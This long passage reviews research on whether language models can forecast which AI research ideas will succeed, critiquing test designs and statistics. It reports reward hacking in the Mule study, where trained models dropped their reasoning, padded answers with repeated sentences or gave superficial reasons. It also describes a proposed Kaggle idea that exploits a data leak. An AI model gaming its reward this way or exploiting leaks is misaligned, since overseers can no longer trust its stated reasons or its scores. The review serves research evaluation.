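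A closer analysis of two of the models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reduced each idea to a single main action. "Integrate" was the action in 34% of the models' ideas and 2% of the human ones. People were about ten times as likely as the models to propose replacing something, such as a component that often fails.

More reasoning made the models' ideas even more uniform. When Qwen3-8B reasoned at length before answering, the share of its ideas about connecting separate work rose from 50% to 71%. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the share rose from 52% to 59%. Giving the models summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts didn't make their ideas more varied either.

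Ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much newer relative of the model in the Stanford studies, named a precise mechanism or obstacle slightly more often than the human ideas did. Yet nearly half or more of Sonnet 4.6's ideas were still about connecting separate lines of work, so better individual ideas apparently don't guarantee a wider range.

A combination of known methods is easy to defend in a proposal because each part has worked before, and a reviewer who hasn't seen them together will find the idea novel. It is much harder to tell without an experiment whether the parts help each other. Differential Confidence Mapping, for example, combined paired comparisons with an existing technique for mapping networks and applied the result to a familiar problem. If many of the model's proposals in the first Stanford study were like this, that would explain why they seemed so novel and then disappointed.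 But Chen and colleagues didn't carry out any of the ideas, so they have no evidence that combinations fail more often than other ideas.

Their comparison also favours the human side in a way that the Stanford studies avoided. All of their human ideas come from published papers, so researchers had already tested them. Researchers drop ideas that fail and revise others as results come in, and the summary of a finished paper describes only the final version. For example, a plan to replace one faulty component may have begun as a vaguer idea, before an early experiment showed which component was at fault. The models could not run experiments. Some of the apparent difference in taste may therefore come from having done the experiments, and a fairer comparison would use proposals that people wrote before starting work.

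## Training models on published comparisons of AI research ideas

Published papers contain thousands of completed comparisons between ideas, though they are a poor record of the ideas researchers start with. A typical machine-learning paper includes a table of scores for its own method and several competing methods on the same benchmarks. Wen and colleagues turned such tables into training data to test whether a language model could learn from past results to predict which of two new ideas will work better.

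### From results tables to labelled pairs

The papers came from ten conferences on language processing, machine learning, computer vision and robotics. Wen and colleagues built the pairs in four steps, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to read the papers:

1. They discarded papers that weren't mainly experimental and extracted the benchmarks, competing ideas and scores from the rest.
2. They had the model summarise each idea without its results. Papers often describe rival methods briefly or unfavourably, so the summary of a rival drew on the paper that had introduced it. If they couldn't find that paper, they dropped the rival.
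3. They paired ideas only within a paper, because two papers may test their methods under different conditions.
4. They labelled as the winner whichever idea did better on more of the benchmarks, and removed ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks.

Suppose a paper compares two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its safety rules, and method A succeeds more often on two of three benchmarks. A is labeled the winner, even if it leads narrowly on those two and loses badly on the third. The label doesn't include the margin, and Bansal and colleagues point out that the forecaster's answer doesn't either.

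Wen and colleagues ended up with 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing, according to both their preprint and their NeurIPS 2025 abstract. Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the original papers for $5 each, losing $3 for a mistake that another student caught. The share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% in the first round of cross-checking to 2.5% in the fourth. Many mistakes were about whether a higher score was better. For example, a high attack success rate is good in a paper about attacks but bad in one about defences. Nobody checked the training pairs, so their error rate is probably at least 11%.

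### What training added

The forecasting system combines a search tool with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. No earlier paper can have compared the two ideas directly, so the tool looks for papers on similar ideas or on components of the new idea. It fetches up to 15 papers per query, summarises them and drops the irrelevant ones. GPT-4.1 then uses the research goal, the two ideas and the summaries to predict which idea will do better.

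Without further training, GPT-4.1 benefited from the search tool only when the tool summarised whole papers. On 600 test pairs, it scored 42% alone, 39% with abstracts and 53% with full-paper summaries. Abstracts made the model favour older ideas.

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on the 6,000 pairs, with only the name of the winner as the answer to each. Its score on the full test set rose from about 52% to 77%. Without this training, none of the models they tried, including OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, scored much above 52%.

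Training the model to explain its reasoning before answering did not help. Wen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write several explanations for each training pair, kept those that ended in the right answer and trained the model on them. The trained model scored 48%. This is probably because a model that is right about half the time reaches the right answer with about half of its worthless explanations, so selecting explanations by their answers leaves many worthless ones in the training data.

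### Asking every question twice

Language models tend to favour an option because of its position, such as the first one listed. Wen and colleagues therefore asked each question twice, swapping the order of the ideas the second time, and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the winning idea both times.

Under this scoring, a model that always picks the first idea scores zero. A model that flips a coin for every question scores 25%, because it has to be right twice on each pair. A guesser scores 50% only if it chooses one idea at random from each pair and picks the same idea both times.

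When Wen and colleagues describe untrained models as no better than random guessing, they are comparing them with this unusually steady guesser. Whether that is fair depends on how often the models contradicted themselves, which they don't report. The score is a product:

score = share of pairs answered consistently × accuracy on those pairs

If the untrained GPT-4.1 was consistent on 70% of pairs, it was right on 74% of those pairs. Deciding the other 30% by coin flip would have brought its overall accuracy to 67%, about the same as that of individual academics in Otis's policy experiments. If it was instead consistent on every pair, it did little better than chance.

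The benefit of training doesn't depend on this unknown. If coin flips decided the inconsistent pairs, a model that scores s under the strict rule would get at least s, and at most (1 + s)/2 if it was never consistently wrong. That gives 52% to 76% for the untrained model and 77% to 88% for the trained one, so the ranges don't overlap, although part of the gain could come from more consistent answers instead of better knowledge. The correlations calculated earlier for this system treated its scores as ordinary pairwise accuracies, so they are probably a little low.

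### The comparison with experts

For a human baseline, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 language-processing researchers, five for each of five topics, such as AI agents and reasoning. About two thirds had published on their topic. They judged 45 pairs, spending an average of nine minutes on each, and the majority view in each group of five counted as the experts' answer. The table also includes the 33 unpublished pairs discussed below. The intervals are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the number of correct answers.

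| Forecaster and test | Correct | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained system, full test set | about 1,220 of 1,585 | 77% | 75–79% |
| Trained system, expert comparison | 29 of 45 | 64.4% | 50–77% |
| Majority of five experts | 22 of 45 | 48.9% | 35–63% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 of 45 | 60.0% | 45–73% |
| Trained system, unpublished projects | 21 of 33 | 63.6% | 47–78% |

The first interval is somewhat too narrow, because it treats the pairs as independent when several can involve the same idea.

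The system beat the experts by seven pairs, which Wen and colleagues call "a large margin". If the system's mistakes were unrelated to the experts', the system alone would have been right on about 15 pairs and the experts alone on about 8. Two equally good forecasters would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. However, the scoring was stricter for the system, which had to be right with each pair shown in both orders, while the experts answered once.

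The experts' opinions contained very little information. They agreed with their own majority 75% of the time, but five people flipping coins would do so 69% of the time. The best expert's score of 60% is even weaker evidence of skill, because Wen and colleagues picked the best person on each topic after seeing the scores. With nine pairs per topic, the best of five coin-flippers would average 69%. The experts may have shared mistakes, or the pairs may have been misleading. Wen and colleagues call these pairs a "challenging" subset, and the system did worse on them too. These results are therefore weak evidence about how experts would do on ordinary pairs.

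### Published winners

A more serious doubt about the 77%, raised at the start, is that a forecaster can do well on published comparisons by spotting which method is the authors' own.

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues for recording failed experiments and presents evidence that researchers in several fields mostly publish successes. It cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim (2024) of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations about fluids. In the review, 93% of the articles claimed to beat traditional methods, and 79% of those claims relied on a weak baseline. In psychology, 96% of ordinary papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of papers that journals had agreed to publish whatever the outcome.

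The way Wen and colleagues built their test set probably strengthens this pattern. Every test pair contains an idea published after 1 June 2024, and both ideas come from one paper, so the newer idea will usually be the paper's own method and the other an older method. As an invented example, suppose that 80% of the pairs are like this, that the paper's own method wins 90% of them, and that the newer idea wins half of the rest. Always picking the newer idea would then score 82%, more than the trained system. Wen and colleagues don't report this rule's score on their data, although it would be easy to calculate.

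*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) reports a baseline that always chooses the more complex of two machine-learning solutions, which scored 50.8% on 18,438 pairs. The two language models it tested scored 58.8% and 61.5%, so they must have used more than complexity.

GPT-4.1 could often work out which idea in a pair is newer, even though Wen and colleagues removed the dates. At least one idea in each pair appeared after the model's training data end, so if it recognises one of them, that one must be the older. With the same fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 improved only from 45% to 54%. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the data contain no trivial shortcut, since a weaker model could have learned one too. But GPT-3.5's training data end in September 2021, so it would have recognised few of the rival methods and couldn't have made good use of a shortcut that depends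 on recognising them.

The best evidence that the system doesn't simply pick the newer idea comes from splitting the test set into pairs that the newer idea won, pairs that the older idea won, and pairs of ideas published within three months of each other. Always picking the newer idea would score 100% on the first group and zero on the second. Wen and colleagues found that their system's accuracy hardly varied between the groups, so it relies on something besides the ideas' ages. However, if older ideas won only 150 of the pairs, the accuracy on that group would have a sampling error of about seven points either way.

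Evidence that the system doesn't follow a simple rule doesn't show that it beats the rule. This matters less to a supervisor than to someone comparing test scores, because the supervisor's candidates are all new and the rule can't choose between them. The pairs published within three months of each other most closely match the supervisor's situation.

Publication also affects what the system learns from its training labels. Authors may spend months tuning their own method and an afternoon on each rival, so a label can reflect which method received more work. The students removed the unfair comparisons they found in the test pairs, but nobody screened the training pairs this way. The losing ideas are also mostly methods that had succeeded in earlier papers. An idea that failed completely rarely appears in the training data, because nobody published it or used it as a rival.

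### Looking for other shortcuts

Wen and colleagues also checked the system for a bias towards longer descriptions and found a slight one. To test for a bias towards famous laboratories, they added the names of ten, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to the descriptions of losing ideas. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the system does not simply favour ideas with a famous name attached, but it may still rely on subtler cues in the descriptions.

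Wen and colleagues then had a language model search for further biases. It looked at five pairs at a time and proposed ways the ideas the system preferred differed from those it rejected, such as being more mathematical or more specialised. After 500 rounds, they kept the 289 differences that matched the actual winner in 25% to 75% of the test pairs.

For each of the 289 features, they compared accuracy on the pairs where the feature pointed to the winner with accuracy on the pairs where it didn't. Accuracy averaged 81.3% on the first group and 68.5% on the second. They flagged 34 features as possible problems because accuracy on the second group was below 62%. For those 34, accuracy on the second group still averaged 61.3%.

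These tests make it unlikely that any one of the proposed features explains the system's success, but they can't exclude a combination. A forecaster with no knowledge of research could use 15 superficial cues, each pointing to the winner 60% of the time and independent of the others, and go with the majority. It would be right on 79% of pairs. It would score 85% on pairs where a particular cue pointed to the winner and 69% on the others, so no single cue would appear to explain its success. These scores would look much like the real system's.

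Real cues overlap, so this forecaster is only an illustration. Some cues may also be good reasons for a prediction, for example if specialised methods do perform better on specialised benchmarks. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that their model relies on spurious features.

### Thirty-three unpublished projects

A test on unpublished projects avoids much of this selection. Wen and colleagues used 35 ideas that Si and colleagues had paid researchers to carry out, about half of them from a language model. They paired each idea with the baseline from its own project and removed ties, which left 33 pairs. The paid researchers did not need a positive result, so failed ideas were as likely to be included as successful ones.

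The system was right on 21 of the 33 pairs, which is consistent with any true accuracy from chance to the level it reached on published papers. Reliably distinguishing a true accuracy of 64% from 50% would take about 100 pairs, or more than 10,000 hours of work at roughly 103 hours per idea.

Here too, always betting on the established method is a baseline to consider alongside guessing. Each pair contains a new idea and an established one, so this strategy would score the share of new ideas that failed. If 21 of the 33 failed, it would match the system. Wen and colleagues don't report how many failed. All the ideas were prompting methods, so the result has little bearing on forecasts for robotics or computer vision, which the published test set does cover.

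### Pairs from leaderboards

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, repeated the approach with much smaller models and different data. They made 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 language-processing leaderboards on Papers with Code, a now-closed website that ranked published methods on each benchmark. The winner of each pair was the idea that did better on one specific benchmark, rather than on a majority of several.

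The two ideas in a pair can come from different papers. This makes the comparison less dependent on any one set of authors, but it introduces the differences in experimental conditions that Wen and colleagues had tried to avoid. For example, a method may rank higher because its authors used a larger model.

Mule and colleagues also dropped pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.8 standard deviations of the scores on that leaderboard, and kept pairs that differed by roughly one, two or three. If scores followed a bell curve, this would exclude about 43% of all possible pairs, including many of the choices that a supervisor would find hardest.

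For their main test, Mule and colleagues divided the ideas on each leaderboard at random within periods, so the test ideas are no newer than the training ideas and compete on the same leaderboards. The test therefore doesn't measure how well a model forecasts later research, and a model that learns which families of methods rank highly on a benchmark can apply that directly. To test how well the skill transfers, they added 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular chemistry, with results from 2024 or later. They also obtained a 1,750-pair version of Wen and colleagues' test set.

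All the scores below use the strict rule of asking in both orders. Qwen3-8B is a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Forecaster | Language-processing leaderboards | Other fields | Wen and colleagues' pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, answering at once | 20% | 4% | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, reasoning first | 25% | 13% | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on bare labels | 77% | 46% | 63% |
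| Qwen3-8B, trained to give reasons (DAPO) | 71% | 48% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to give reasons (Dr. GRPO) | 71% | 49% | 67% |
| GPT-5, untrained, most reasoning | 61% | 46% | not reported |

Qwen3-8B's 3% in the last column shows how strongly the scoring rule can affect a result, because the model must have chosen by position nearly every time. Mule and colleagues give 25% as the score for random guessing, whereas Wen and colleagues used the same rule but put it at about 50%. The trained models gave consistent answers on more than 85% of the leaderboard pairs, so at least part of the jump from 20% to 77% comes from greater consistency.

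The same uncertainty applies to the trained model's lead over GPT-5. If GPT-5 was consistent on 80% of the pairs, it was right on 76% of those. A user who settled the rest by coin flip would be right on 71% of all pairs, which would narrow the gap considerably.

In other fields, the trained models did no better than GPT-5 or only slightly better. The best of them scored 49%. If it was consistent 85% of the time, it would have been right on only 58% of its consistent answers. The pairs in this test were more recent and included close contests and unfamiliar subjects, so we can't tell which of these changes lowered the scores. A supervisor would usually face recent ideas and close contests, and sometimes unfamiliar subjects as well.

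The 67% score on Wen and colleagues' pairs is better evidence of transfer. Mule and colleagues compare it with the 51% that GPT-4.1 scored without training on the task, but it is ten percentage points below the score of the system that Wen and colleagues had trained on similar papers. The test papers appeared after June 2024 and Qwen3-8B came out in April 2025, so its training data may include some of them. Both sets of pairs also come from published work, where new methods usually win, and a model that learned this pattern from one set could apply it to the other.

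Mule and colleagues checked whether the models relied on superficial cues, with mixed results. Rewording the winning idea made little difference to accuracy, but almost all the trained models strongly favoured newer ideas on the pairs with the widest gaps. Mule and colleagues argue that recent ideas are often stronger. That is true on a leaderboard, since methods improve from year to year, but it doesn't help in choosing between two ideas proposed in the same week.

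### Training models to state their reasons

A supervisor might trust a forecast more if it came with reasons. The abstract of an earlier version of the leaderboard study, *Forecasting Research Success Through Learned Comparison of Scientific Ideas*, calls models that explain their choices "transparent filters enabling oversight".

Mule and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in two stages. They first had it imitate 170 explanations, taken from papers, of why one method had beaten another. This taught it the form of an argument but little about which idea wins, and it scored only 38%. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful attempts. For each pair of ideas, the model wrote four answers with reasons. An answer gained 3 points if it named the winner and lost 3 if it didn't, and it could gain or lose up to one more point for its format. Training then made answers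 that scored above the average of the four more likely. Two variants of this method, DAPO and Dr. GRPO, both raised the score to 71%.

The reward depended only on the verdict and the format, not on the quality of the reasons. When Mule and colleagues skipped the imitation stage, the model gradually stopped reasoning and went straight to the answer, yet it scored 73%. When they penalised short answers, it repeated three or four sentences to fill the space. With Dr. GRPO, the explanations shrank to superficial remarks, such as that one idea was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. That model also did best on Wen and colleagues' pairs, as one would expect if newer ideas usually win there, though this isn't proof.

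Only the variant that combined imitation with DAPO kept producing coherent explanations. Even these may not show how the model made its choice, since it could pick a winner from cues it never mentions and then write a plausible argument for it. Mule and colleagues didn't alter the argument to see whether the verdict changed, which would be one way to check. The original explanations have a similar weakness because authors wrote them after seeing the results.

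### Predicting scores from descriptions

The first work on forecasting from papers predicted single scores. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, trace one line of this work to Xia and colleagues (2020), who filled in missing entries in tables of known results. The 2020 method needed hand-chosen features and couldn't handle a new task known only from a description.

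In one test, *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) gives a language model some of a system's known scores and the results of five similar systems, and asks it to predict a missing score. It then repeats the test with the names replaced by labels such as "Benchmark A". Any difference between the two versions comes from what the model knows about the named systems and benchmarks. A comparable test for research ideas would be harder to design, because removing the details a model might recognise could also remove the substance of the idea.

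Park and colleagues instead ask the forecaster to predict a score, on a scale from 0 to 100, from a description alone. Their dataset, called Precog in the first version of the paper and now EvalCast, contains 2,290 descriptions of benchmarks and test conditions, each with the score that GPT-4 or GPT-4o achieved.

On results from 2025, GPT-5's forecasts were off by 14.8 points on average, compared with 23.0 for predicting the overall mean every time, and their correlation with the actual scores was 0.62. In a small pilot, seven PhD students who made 20 forecasts each were off by 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for predicting the mean. GPT-5 was much better at ordering variants of the same test by difficulty, and it was right more often when the gap between variants was wider.

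Selection by authors should matter less here. Everyone tested the same two commercial models, usually without a stake in their success, so spotting the authors' own method doesn't help predict the results. Authors do choose which benchmarks to publish, and they are less likely to publish one that every model passes easily. But forecasting how hard a benchmark will be for a fixed model is a different task from forecasting whether a new idea will work, and success at one doesn't imply success at the other.

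Leaks are still a risk. Park and colleagues found that GPT-5, using its ordinary web search, could identify the source paper for about 70% of the records. When they switched to a search that blocked those papers, the average error on the older records was 14.0 points, only slightly lower than the 14.7 points without any search.

Park and colleagues also collected 79 results from newly released papers and had GPT-5 forecast them before search engines had indexed the papers. GPT-5 couldn't have memorised these results. With a search tool, it was off by 14.1 points on average, and by 9.3 on the 23 forecasts where it was more than 50% confident. The descriptions it was given came from finished papers, however, and Park and colleagues caution that a real proposal may leave open details that a finished paper has settled.

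## Predicting machine-learning runs that have not been published

When researchers test forecasters on newly run experiments, the forecasters cannot have memorised the results, and no author has selected which results to publish. Several groups tested language models this way in 2026. They mostly used general-purpose models, whereas Wen and colleagues had trained theirs on published papers. Some groups asked only for forecasts, while others used the forecasts to choose which experiments an AI agent would run.

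### Forecasting a change to a working program

Bansal and colleagues used eight past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. The tasks included spotting toxic comments, naming dog breeds from photos and predicting New York taxi fares. For each competition, they started from a program that ranked near the middle of the leaderboard, so that changes could improve or worsen its score.

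OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and the open model Kimi K3 proposed the changes. On each task, each model suggested four changes to the starting program and then two further changes to each of the four new programs, for a total of 12 ideas per model and task, or 288 in all. Each model wrote the code for its own ideas, and each program ran once, for at most 15 minutes. Bansal and colleagues dropped 19 ideas because the run failed or a forecaster gave no usable answer, which left 269.

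Five models made the forecasts: these three, Claude Opus 5.5, and the open model GLM-5.3. Each read the task, the current program and its score, the idea, and the exact lines of code that would change, and then predicted the new score.

The tasks use different scales. Errors on taxi fares are in dollars, for example, while the measure for toxic comments can't exceed 1. To pool results across tasks, Bansal and colleagues divided each change in score, actual or predicted, by σ, the standard deviation of all the actual changes on that task, and reversed the sign where lower scores are better. For one program, adding a second model cut the error from 0.432 to 0.361, an improvement of 0.071. If σ on that task were 0.05 (an invented figure), the idea would count as +1.4σ.

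| Forecaster | R-squared | Slope, forecasts on results | Slope, results on forecasts | Direction right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 69% |

Under the normal model from earlier, Opus 5.5 would correctly order about 75% of random pairs of ideas, and Kimi K3 about 62%.

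All five models underestimated large changes. When an idea gained 2σ, Opus 5.5 had forecast about 1.2σ on average, and Kimi K3 less than 0.5σ. But the second slope, the one that matters to a supervisor who sees only forecasts, is also below 1 for every model, so the supervisor should still shrink any of these forecasts by a fifth to two fifths.

The best forecaster was badly wrong about one of the dog-breed ideas. The program trained a simple classifier on 2,048 features of each photo, then used the classifier's weights as the starting point for a neural network. GPT-6 Astra proposed making the penalty on large weights ten times as strong in the first step, arguing that smaller weights are safer when there are few labelled photos per breed. Opus 5.5 forecast a change of −1.29σ and Kimi K3 forecast −0.17σ, but the actual change was +1.00σ. Kimi K3 also predicted the wrong direction, but it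 came closer because it rarely predicts large changes.

Opus 5.5 did much better on an idea for *Random Acts of Pizza*, a task to predict which requests for free pizza on Reddit succeed. Fable 5.1 suggested adding an input for whether the data includes the name of the person who gave the pizza. Opus 5.5 forecast a change of +2.96σ, and the actual change was +2.75σ. But a named giver almost proves that the request succeeded, so the idea exploits a leak in the data, and a supervisor would probably not want to reward it.

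Accuracy varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5's R-squared was 0.94 on toxic comments and 0.39 on dog breeds, while Astra's ranged from 0.02 to 0.81. The two image tasks were the hardest for Opus 5.5. Some of these differences are probably luck, because each task has only about 34 ideas, so a few large effects can dominate its R-squared. The pizza idea alone accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation on its task.

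### Ideas that were meant to fail

For half of the ideas, Bansal and colleagues asked the proposing model for a change that would make the score worse, so that there would be plenty of failures to forecast. Each idea still had to be something a competent researcher might suggest in good faith, and its description couldn't hint at whether the change was expected to help or hurt.

This probably made the directions easier to predict. The requested direction is a forecast by the model that proposed the idea, and a forecaster with similar beliefs will tend to agree with it. Ideas meant to help raised the score 67% of the time on average (88% for Fable 5.1, 62% for Astra and 52% for Kimi K3). Ideas meant to hurt raised it 19% of the time. Someone who knew only what each idea was meant to do would therefore get about 74% of the directions right. Opus 5.5 did eight percentage points better than that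 and Astra did two points better, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did worse.

In real use, every idea is meant to help, so knowing that doesn't help anyone choose between them. Answering "better" every time would be right for 88% of Fable 5.1's sincere proposals, a higher score than any forecaster achieved on the full set, but it would be useless as a filter because it would never reject a proposal. Weak proposers leave more for a filter to remove, as almost half of Kimi K3's sincere proposals failed to help.

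Mixing ideas meant to help with ideas meant to hurt may also raise R-squared. As a hypothetical example, suppose the first group gained 0.5σ on average and the second lost 0.5σ. A forecaster who knew only which group each idea belonged to would then get an R-squared of 0.25, about half of Opus 5.5's figure. Bansal and colleagues don't report the forecasters' scores on only the ideas meant to help, which would be the best guide to real use.

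### What the forecasts depend on

Two other possible faults in the test turned out to be minor. The first is that an idea's result might depend on which model writes the code. Bansal and colleagues had Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each implement the same 66 ideas, and for 58 of them the two models' results differed by less than 0.25σ. The exceptions were mostly vague ideas, such as using additional data without saying which, and runs that one model cut short.

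The second is that models might be too optimistic about their own ideas. A model's forecasts for its own ideas were only 0.01σ higher (95% interval −0.06σ to 0.08σ), after adjusting for the model's general optimism and for how the other forecasters rated the same idea. This is reassuring for anyone who wants the same model to propose ideas and forecast their results. But these models were not rewarded for optimistic forecasts, and the result may not hold for a model that is.

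More reasoning helped the stronger models. Opus 5.5's R-squared rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest, while the R-squared of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 hardly changed. The three strongest models were less accurate when they saw only the idea and not the code. This matters because supervisors usually have to choose between research directions before anyone has written the code.

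Each idea was run only once, so nobody knows how much of the remaining error a perfect forecaster could have avoided. The competitions are also old and widely discussed online. The models' training data couldn't have included these results, but it may well have included discussions of what tends to work on these datasets.

### Choosing experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn avoided that problem by writing eight new tasks and keeping them secret. Their benchmark mainly tests whether a model chooses good experiments, and separately tests whether it can predict results.

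The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The Researcher then designs the next experiment. Because the same model writes the code for every Researcher, differences in the final score should come mostly from how each Researcher chooses and interprets experiments.

Jaffe and Sherburn published one task that they didn't use in the benchmark. The Researcher has to select 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text from about five billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. The goal is for a small model trained on the selection to predict clean text well in all nine. In their example, the first experiment takes an equal number of tokens from each language without filtering, as a baseline for later selections.

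Each Researcher gets 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to do the Researcher's job, at least two per task, and used the best attempt on each task as the baseline.

They compare a model with this baseline by its compute multiplier, which is the computing time the baseline needs to reach a score divided by the time the model needs. Since two runs rarely end with the same score, they use the final score of the weaker run as the target. If the expert finishes after 40 hours and the model passes the expert's final score after 20, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model finishes after 40 hours with a score that the expert passed after 10, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. They take the geometric mean of the multipliers, so 2 and 0.5 average to 1.

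The best model, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Fable 5.1 followed with 1.72 and Astra with 1.60, though their intervals include 1. Opus 5.5's lead in final scores was smaller, at 14% over the best experts when measured from a naive solution. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

The baseline is demanding because it uses the experts' best result from several attempts, while the model's figure is an average of six attempts per task. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and the multipliers often differ between them by orders of magnitude.

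The tasks also have fast and reliable scoring, which much research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multipliers of two older models fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The models also had weaknesses that don't show in the average. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs and then ignored any single improvement smaller than that, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

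### Predicting the same experiments

For the prediction test, Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments with unpublished results from 120 of these runs, covering four of the tasks. The forecaster reads the task, the description of one experiment, and the descriptions and scores of earlier experiments in the same run. It then predicts that one experiment's score.

The two naive baselines are to predict that each experiment will match the run's last score or that it will match the best score so far. On the scale described earlier, where 1 is the typical difference between successive scores, the first has an average error of 0.61 and the second 0.56, and the noise floor is 0.21. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that models have closed half the gap between the last-score baseline and the noise floor, which puts their error at about 0.41, roughly a quarter less than that of the best-score baseline.

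The true floor is probably higher than 0.21, because the estimate leaves out differences in how the programmer might implement the same description. Jaffe and Sherburn also removed experiments whose descriptions referred to earlier ones. This made the questions self-contained, but it excluded many of the follow-up experiments that make up ordinary research.

Whether models that predict better also choose better experiments is harder to say. The five models that Bansal and colleagues tested rank in exactly the same order by R-squared as by compute multiplier:

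| Model | R-squared on Kaggle changes | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 2.30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 1.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 1.60 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.45 |

Two unrelated rankings would match perfectly only once in 120 times, but two unrelated skills could easily produce the same table because stronger models do better at most things. The trends over time don't suggest a close connection either. Forecasting error has fallen by about 0.05 a year, while the compute multiplier of leading models began doubling every three months in December 2025. However, the two scales are too different for this comparison to show whether the skills are closely connected.

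Jaffe and Sherburn also changed how much one model thinks. They made Claude Opus 5.0 keep working during each experiment until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It then often wrote numerical forecasts before seeing results and listed conditions for abandoning an experiment. Its compute multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, but the 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18. The model also read more of the literature, so any improvement may not have come from forecasting.

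A better test is to keep the model that generates ideas the same and change only how the agent picks among them.

### A judge inside the search

Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, ran this test, mostly at Meta. Their research agent searches for a good machine-learning program by building a tree. It starts with a few programs, then repeatedly modifies the one with the best score so far, runs the new version and adds it to the tree. It normally writes one new version at a time, but with the judge it writes 15 and runs only the one the judge picks.

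The judge is an ordinary language model with no further training. Foster and colleagues found in early trials that models were unreliable at predicting scores, so they ask the judge only to compare candidates. It reads the task, the plans and code of two candidates, and earlier programs from the tree with their scores, then picks the candidate with the better long-term prospects, tolerating bugs that would be easy to fix. The winner of each comparison advances in a knockout tournament, which takes 14 comparisons to reduce 15 candidates to one.

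They first tested the judge on 1,000 pairs of programs from old searches. The correct answer was the program in each pair that reached the higher score, either itself or through later modifications. This rewards judges for looking beyond the immediate result, but the agent had spent more time improving programs with good early scores, so those had more chances to reach a high score.

GPT-5 was right on 65% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 67%. Having Opus 4.8 weigh the arguments of all three raised accuracy to 69%. These figures exclude near-ties. In an earlier trial that included them, GPT-5 scored 59% with the instructions that worked best. An agent also has to choose between near-ties, though a wrong choice there matters little.

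The judge was right 81% of the time when its reasoning cited at least five earlier scores from the search, and 65% of the time when it cited none. It was right slightly less often when it discussed the models' architecture. These are only correlations, and some comparisons may have had more relevant evidence available.

### What pilot experiments add

Researchers often try an idea on a small scale before committing to a full run, and Foster and colleagues built a second judge that does the same. An agent with its own chip writes and runs short tests of the candidates, and another model suggests which test to run next. The judge reads the findings before it chooses.

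To fit the time limit, the agent usually trained for fewer steps, used part of the data, or checked the result on one split instead of several. It also tended to stop early, so Foster and colleagues told it that it had 45 minutes when it actually had five, which made its choices more accurate.

| What GPT-5 has to go on | Pairs right |
|---|---|
| Code and earlier results only | 65% |
| Plus pilots of 5 minutes | 79% |
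| Plus pilots of 30 minutes | 83% |
| Plus pilots of 4 hours | 84% |

Five minutes of pilots improved accuracy by 14 percentage points, and nearly four more hours added less than six points. Under the normal model, the first five minutes raise the correlation between predictions and results from about 0.44 to 0.78, though both values are somewhat too high because the test leaves out near-ties.

A pilot can mislead if it removes what makes an idea work. Choices were less accurate when the agent tested on only part of the data, dropped the schedule that adjusts the learning rate during training, or simplified the methods for creating varied training examples. Some ideas may have no useful small version, for example if they only help large models. The candidates here were well suited to pilots because they were complete programs that could run on one chip within a day.

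### Whether the judge saves full runs

Foster and colleagues then tested both judges in the full search, on 20 tasks with ten runs of 24 hours each. Qwen3.6-27B both wrote the programs and served as the judge, so any improvement can't come from using a stronger model as the judge. On their scale, 0 is the worst score any agent achieved and 1 is the best published result.

| How the agent picks from the candidates | Score after 24 hours | Share of the perfect judge's gain |
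|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 0% |
| Judge reads the code | 0.711 | 42% |
| Judge also runs 5-minute pilots | 0.729 | 70% |
| Perfect judge | 0.748 | 100% |

The perfect judge ran every candidate and chose the one with the best validation score, but only the chosen run counted towards its 24 hours. No real judge could do this, and the gain was still only 0.064. Choosing better among modifications of the same program apparently has limited value, perhaps because the agent gets many more chances to improve on a poor choice.

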